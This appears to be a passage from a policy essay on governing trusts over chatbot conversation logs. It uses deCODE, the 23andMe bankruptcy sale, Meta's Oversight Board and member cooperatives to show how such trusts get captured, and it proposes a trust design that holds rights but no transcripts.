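**deCODE.** In 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law that allowed a private company to build a database of the whole nation's health records. The government gave the licence to deCODE genetics, an Icelandic company with American investors, in 2000. The database would include everyone who did not opt out, and about 20,000 of some 280,000 Icelanders opted out. One woman went to court to keep her dead father's records out of the database, because they could reveal facts about her. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 2003, finding that the law did not protect privacy well enough, and deCODE never built the database. It relied instead on volunteers who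 gave their consent, eventually well over 100,000.

Under Iceland's biobank law, whoever holds a licence for a collection of samples does not own them and may not sell them or use them as security for a loan. When deCODE went bankrupt in 2009, this rule prevented its creditors from selling the samples, but it did not prevent anyone from buying the business that held them. A group of investors did so in January 2010, and the American drug company Amgen bought it from them in 2012 for $415 million. Volunteers could withdraw, but they had no vote on either sale.

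In 2013 Iceland's data protection authority refused to let deCODE use volunteers' DNA to estimate the genes of relatives who had never taken part and then link those estimates to hospital records. A trustee acting only for the volunteers would have had no clear duty to object.

**23andMe** is an American company that tests customers' saliva for ancestry and disease risk. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 breach in which hackers accessed the data of about 7 million people. It had about 13 million customers that June, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*, and more than 80% of them had agreed to take part in medical research.

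23andMe first offered to hire a "data representative" for its customers, but federal and state officials wanted an outside appointment (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data*, 2025). The company agreed, and the US Trustee, a government official who supervises bankruptcies, appointed Neil Richards, a law professor, as privacy ombudsman. His tasks included examining the buyer's security and what customers might gain or lose from a sale (Guerrini and McGuire, *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*, 2025).

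Richards reported on 11 June that 23andMe had warned in every version of its formal privacy statement since 2007 that personal data could be sold along with the business. Elsewhere on its website, however, the company told customers that they controlled their genetic information. Richards could not conclude with certainty that a sale was consistent with the company's policies, and could not rule out a breach of state genetic privacy laws. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* notes that he was most doubtful about customers who had joined before June 2022, when the statement first mentioned bankruptcy.

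He recommended that the company obtain separate, express consent from each customer before transferring their data. Failing that, the buyer could hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. He thought a third option, telling customers about the sale and their right to delete their data, was much weaker.

Bidding opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won the auction with $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute then offered $305 million. Regeneron did not raise its bid, so the customers' data went to TTAM, a non-profit that Anne Wojcicki had set up after the bankruptcy filing. Wojcicki co-founded 23andMe and was its chief executive when hackers broke in. She led TTAM and sat on its board of three, and she and her affiliates provided all its money.

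More than thirty states objected at first, and five still opposed the sale when Judge Brian Walsh approved it without requiring fresh consent. He agreed with the states that bankruptcy law does not generally override their limits on transferring personal data. But he noted that 23andMe could reorganise and make TTAM its owner. No data would then leave the company, so the laws on transfers would not apply. Iceland's rule about samples had the same gap. A trust's founding document should therefore treat a change in who controls the trust as a transfer of the data.

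About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing. After UK Biobank's data appeared for sale, only about one volunteer in 2,700 withdrew. The right to leave evidently matters most when people hear about a sale beforehand and can act on it in minutes. But nobody asked the other seven in eight customers for consent before transferring them to the new owner, and some of them had probably not logged in for years.

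TTAM promised to permanently keep customers' rights to delete their data and opt out of research, to share nothing with insurers, and to accept limits on resale. It also planned to set up its own privacy advisory board.

The ruling also shows that a trust holding copies of chat logs could not fully rely on a promise in a privacy policy never to sell them. After hearing from an ombudsman, an American bankruptcy court can approve a sale that breaks such a promise. Non-profits are more constrained, since even in bankruptcy they may sell property only as the ordinary law on transfers by non-profits allows. The ombudsman's review depends on somebody asking for it. Walsh knew of only one earlier sale of genetic data like this one, by a company called Invitae, and nobody in that case had requested an ombudsman.

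### Dependence on the company under review

Facebook, now Meta, created its Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In 2019 the company committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. The trust owns the company that employs the board's staff, so Meta does not pay them directly. Facebook chose the first trustees and the board's four co-chairs. Facebook and the co-chairs then picked the other original members together.

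Meta's funding does not seem to have led the board to favour the company, since the board has overruled it in most of the cases it has decided. Fixing the funding in advance probably helped. But the company expected the first sum to last about six years, and it added $150 million in 2022. A fixed sum protects a body's independence only until the money starts to run out, after which the body depends on its sponsor's goodwill for more.

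Meta kept more influence through the board's remit and the information it gave the board. It agreed to obey rulings on individual posts, but it treats the board's policy recommendations as advice. In 2021 the board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech without first referring the change to the board, which later criticised the company for acting hastily.

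The trust exists to fund and protect the board. Its trustees owe no duty of loyalty to Facebook's users, so users can't sue if the trustees neglect their interests.

A chatbot provider could copy this arrangement without giving up much control. Its trust might rule on whether the provider had mishandled the pregnant woman's conversation, while the provider still decided whether to train on everyone's chats by default. Users might find the rulings fair but have no control over the most important uses of their conversations.

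### Control by an active minority

Member ownership removes the outside sponsor, but a small group of insiders can take control. Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas supplies electricity to more than 200,000 homes and businesses. Each member had one vote, but the directors chose the committee that nominated candidates, and sitting directors went unchallenged for years. Members sued in 2007 over spending and self-dealing. The cooperative then opened its nominations and meetings, and held contested elections from 2008. In 2010 a jury convicted the former general manager of crimes that included misapplying fiduciary property. He had steered the cooperative's money to his brother and a director's son.

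The missing safeguard was a practical way for members to remove their directors. The directors had a fiduciary duty throughout, but it had little effect until members paid for a lawsuit and prosecutors took an interest.

Low turnout makes this kind of control easy. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research group, reported in 2016 that at nearly three quarters of the electricity cooperatives it examined, fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections. If 5% of a chat-log trust's 100,000 members voted, 2,501 organised people could fill every seat. They might be privacy campaigners who wanted to refuse all research, or people who had joined hoping to be paid.

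Britain's building societies are savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers. In the 1990s, people opened accounts at them in order to vote for turning a society into a bank and collect free shares. In 1999, one member proposed converting Bradford & Bingley. The board opposed the proposal, but most of those who voted supported it. The society became a bank in 2000, and the government had to nationalise it in 2008.

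Nationwide, the largest society, had already found an effective defence. From November 1997 it required new members to donate any conversion windfall to charity, which removed the reason to join for the windfall. A data trust could adopt the same rule for any money from selling the trust or its members' logs.

When voting power depends on how many tokens someone holds, a person with enough money can win control without organising other voters. In April 2022 someone took over Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, by borrowing about $1 billion just long enough to win a vote that handed over its reserves.

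| Case | Safeguard that was missing or weak | Safeguard that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Data Trust, Toronto | Enforceable duty to residents, independent appointment | A public body that could refuse the plan |
| deCODE, Iceland | Limits on selling the company itself | The courts, the data regulator and the ban on selling samples |
| 23andMe | Fresh consent before a sale | An ombudsman appointed from outside, and the right to delete |
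| Meta's Oversight Board | A duty to users, and a remit that the sponsor could not limit | Funding fixed in advance |
| Pedernales | Open nominations and member recall | A members' lawsuit, then criminal law |
| Bradford & Bingley | A rule giving windfalls to charity | None |

Ostrom's principles, as Garrido-Merchán sets them out, also call for quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Members of most of these bodies had to go to court or had no remedy. A chat-log trust should have an outside complaints officer who is free for members to use and whose rulings bind the trustee.

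### Who should found a trust over chat logs

A trust's exposure to capture depends largely on who founds it. The table covers the four kinds of capture for trusts set up by the most likely founders, assuming each trust has only the safeguards that usually come with its form.

| Founder | Sponsor shapes the rules | New owner takes over | Trust depends on those it oversees | Small group takes control |
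|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Open | Open if the provider merges or is sold | Open | Mostly closed, because users have few votes |
| Users | Mostly closed | Open unless the founding document prevents it | Open if the trust accepts the provider's money | Open |
| Statute | Open to lobbying | Mostly closed | Open to pressure from the government of the day | Mostly closed |
| Charity | Open to major donors | Limited by charity law | Open if the provider donates | Open if the board chooses its own successors |

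The advantage of a trust founded by the AI provider is that the company could build the trustee's decisions into its own training and advertising systems, as the agricultural businesses behind JoinData did for farmers. For the trust to be credible, an outside body would have to appoint the trustees, the trust deed would have to cover training and advertising explicitly, and the funding would have to be irrevocable, with any renewal settled years before the money ran out. A provider that accepted all this would give up most of its reasons for founding its own trust.

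**A users' trust** starts with trustees who have the right loyalties, but it probably has no money and a low turnout in its elections. It could fill some board seats by lot, as for a citizens' jury, so that an organised group could not win them all. It could also let a small share of members, say 2%, force a vote on removing a trustee. The trustees would still be tempted to accept the provider's money.

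A statute could require providers to recognise the trust, which no private founder can do. But Iceland's health database also began with a statute, and the courts protected people from it. A government might also want access to the logs, so the statute would need to forbid this access and have several independent bodies appoint the trustees.

**A charity** must serve a public purpose, which makes it harder to sell off but also weakens its loyalty to individual members. UK Biobank's managers could defend giving insurers' consultants access to its data as health research, even though some volunteers felt misled. A charity would suit members who want to support research but would be a poor way to bargain for payments.

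A users' trust under a public regulator seems the safest of these, because its worst weakness, control by a small group, has practical remedies. The regulator could check the trust's accounts, approve any change of control and hold a reserve to pay for closing it down. The EU's existing neutrality rules provide part of this. In *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus*, EDRi argues that the bill should keep registration compulsory, with all the attached duties. If registration were voluntary, a captured trust would be unlikely to submit to inspection.

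### A trust that never holds the transcripts

Even a loyal trustee may make matters worse, because she is one more person who could read, lose or have to surrender intimate conversations. This objection is strong for trusts that collect exported copies. 23andMe and UK Biobank both had far more money than a new trust would, and both lost control of sensitive data.

But a trust can hold rights without holding data, like the brokers that Duncan describes. For chat logs, it could work as follows:

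1. The pregnant woman signs a mandate that lets the trustee object to uses of her logs, withdraw her consent and complain to a regulator. The mandate leaves out the rights of access and portability, so the trustee cannot ask for her conversations.
2. The trustee records the woman's contact details, her provider and her choices. She does not record the pregnancy.
3. The trustee sends the provider the instruction, and the provider asks the woman to confirm it inside the chatbot.
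4. The provider sends its confirmation to both of them.
5. The trustee checks compliance with dummy accounts. Members who want to help can run software on their own computers that reports only whether a planted phrase or a forbidden advertisement appeared.
6. If a dispute turns on what the woman wrote, she chooses the passage and sends it directly to the regulator or to her own lawyer.

A thief who broke into this trust would find a list of names and preferences, which is much less harmful than an archive of conversations. But membership of a trust for people with bipolar disorder reveals a diagnosis, so a general trust would be safer than a specialised one. A court could still demand the list.

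This design also prevents the trustee from running a secure research environment or comparing members' archives with a provider's training records, both of which would be useful. Members who want to donate their logs to research would need a separate body, with its own safeguards and consent. The trustee of the no-data trust should have no share in that body's income, or she would gain by steering members towards it.

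A trustee who holds no data cannot leak it, but if captured she could still agree to bad terms or quietly stop sending objections. To limit the risk of bad terms, the mandate can let her refuse uses on her own but require each member's consent before she permits one. It should also lapse if the trust changes hands, so that a buyer would acquire no authority over anyone's logs. A failure to send objections is harder to prevent, because members might still believe they were protected. The provider should therefore send its confirmations to members as well as to the trustee, so that someone who joined in March and has heard nothing by June would know to ask why.
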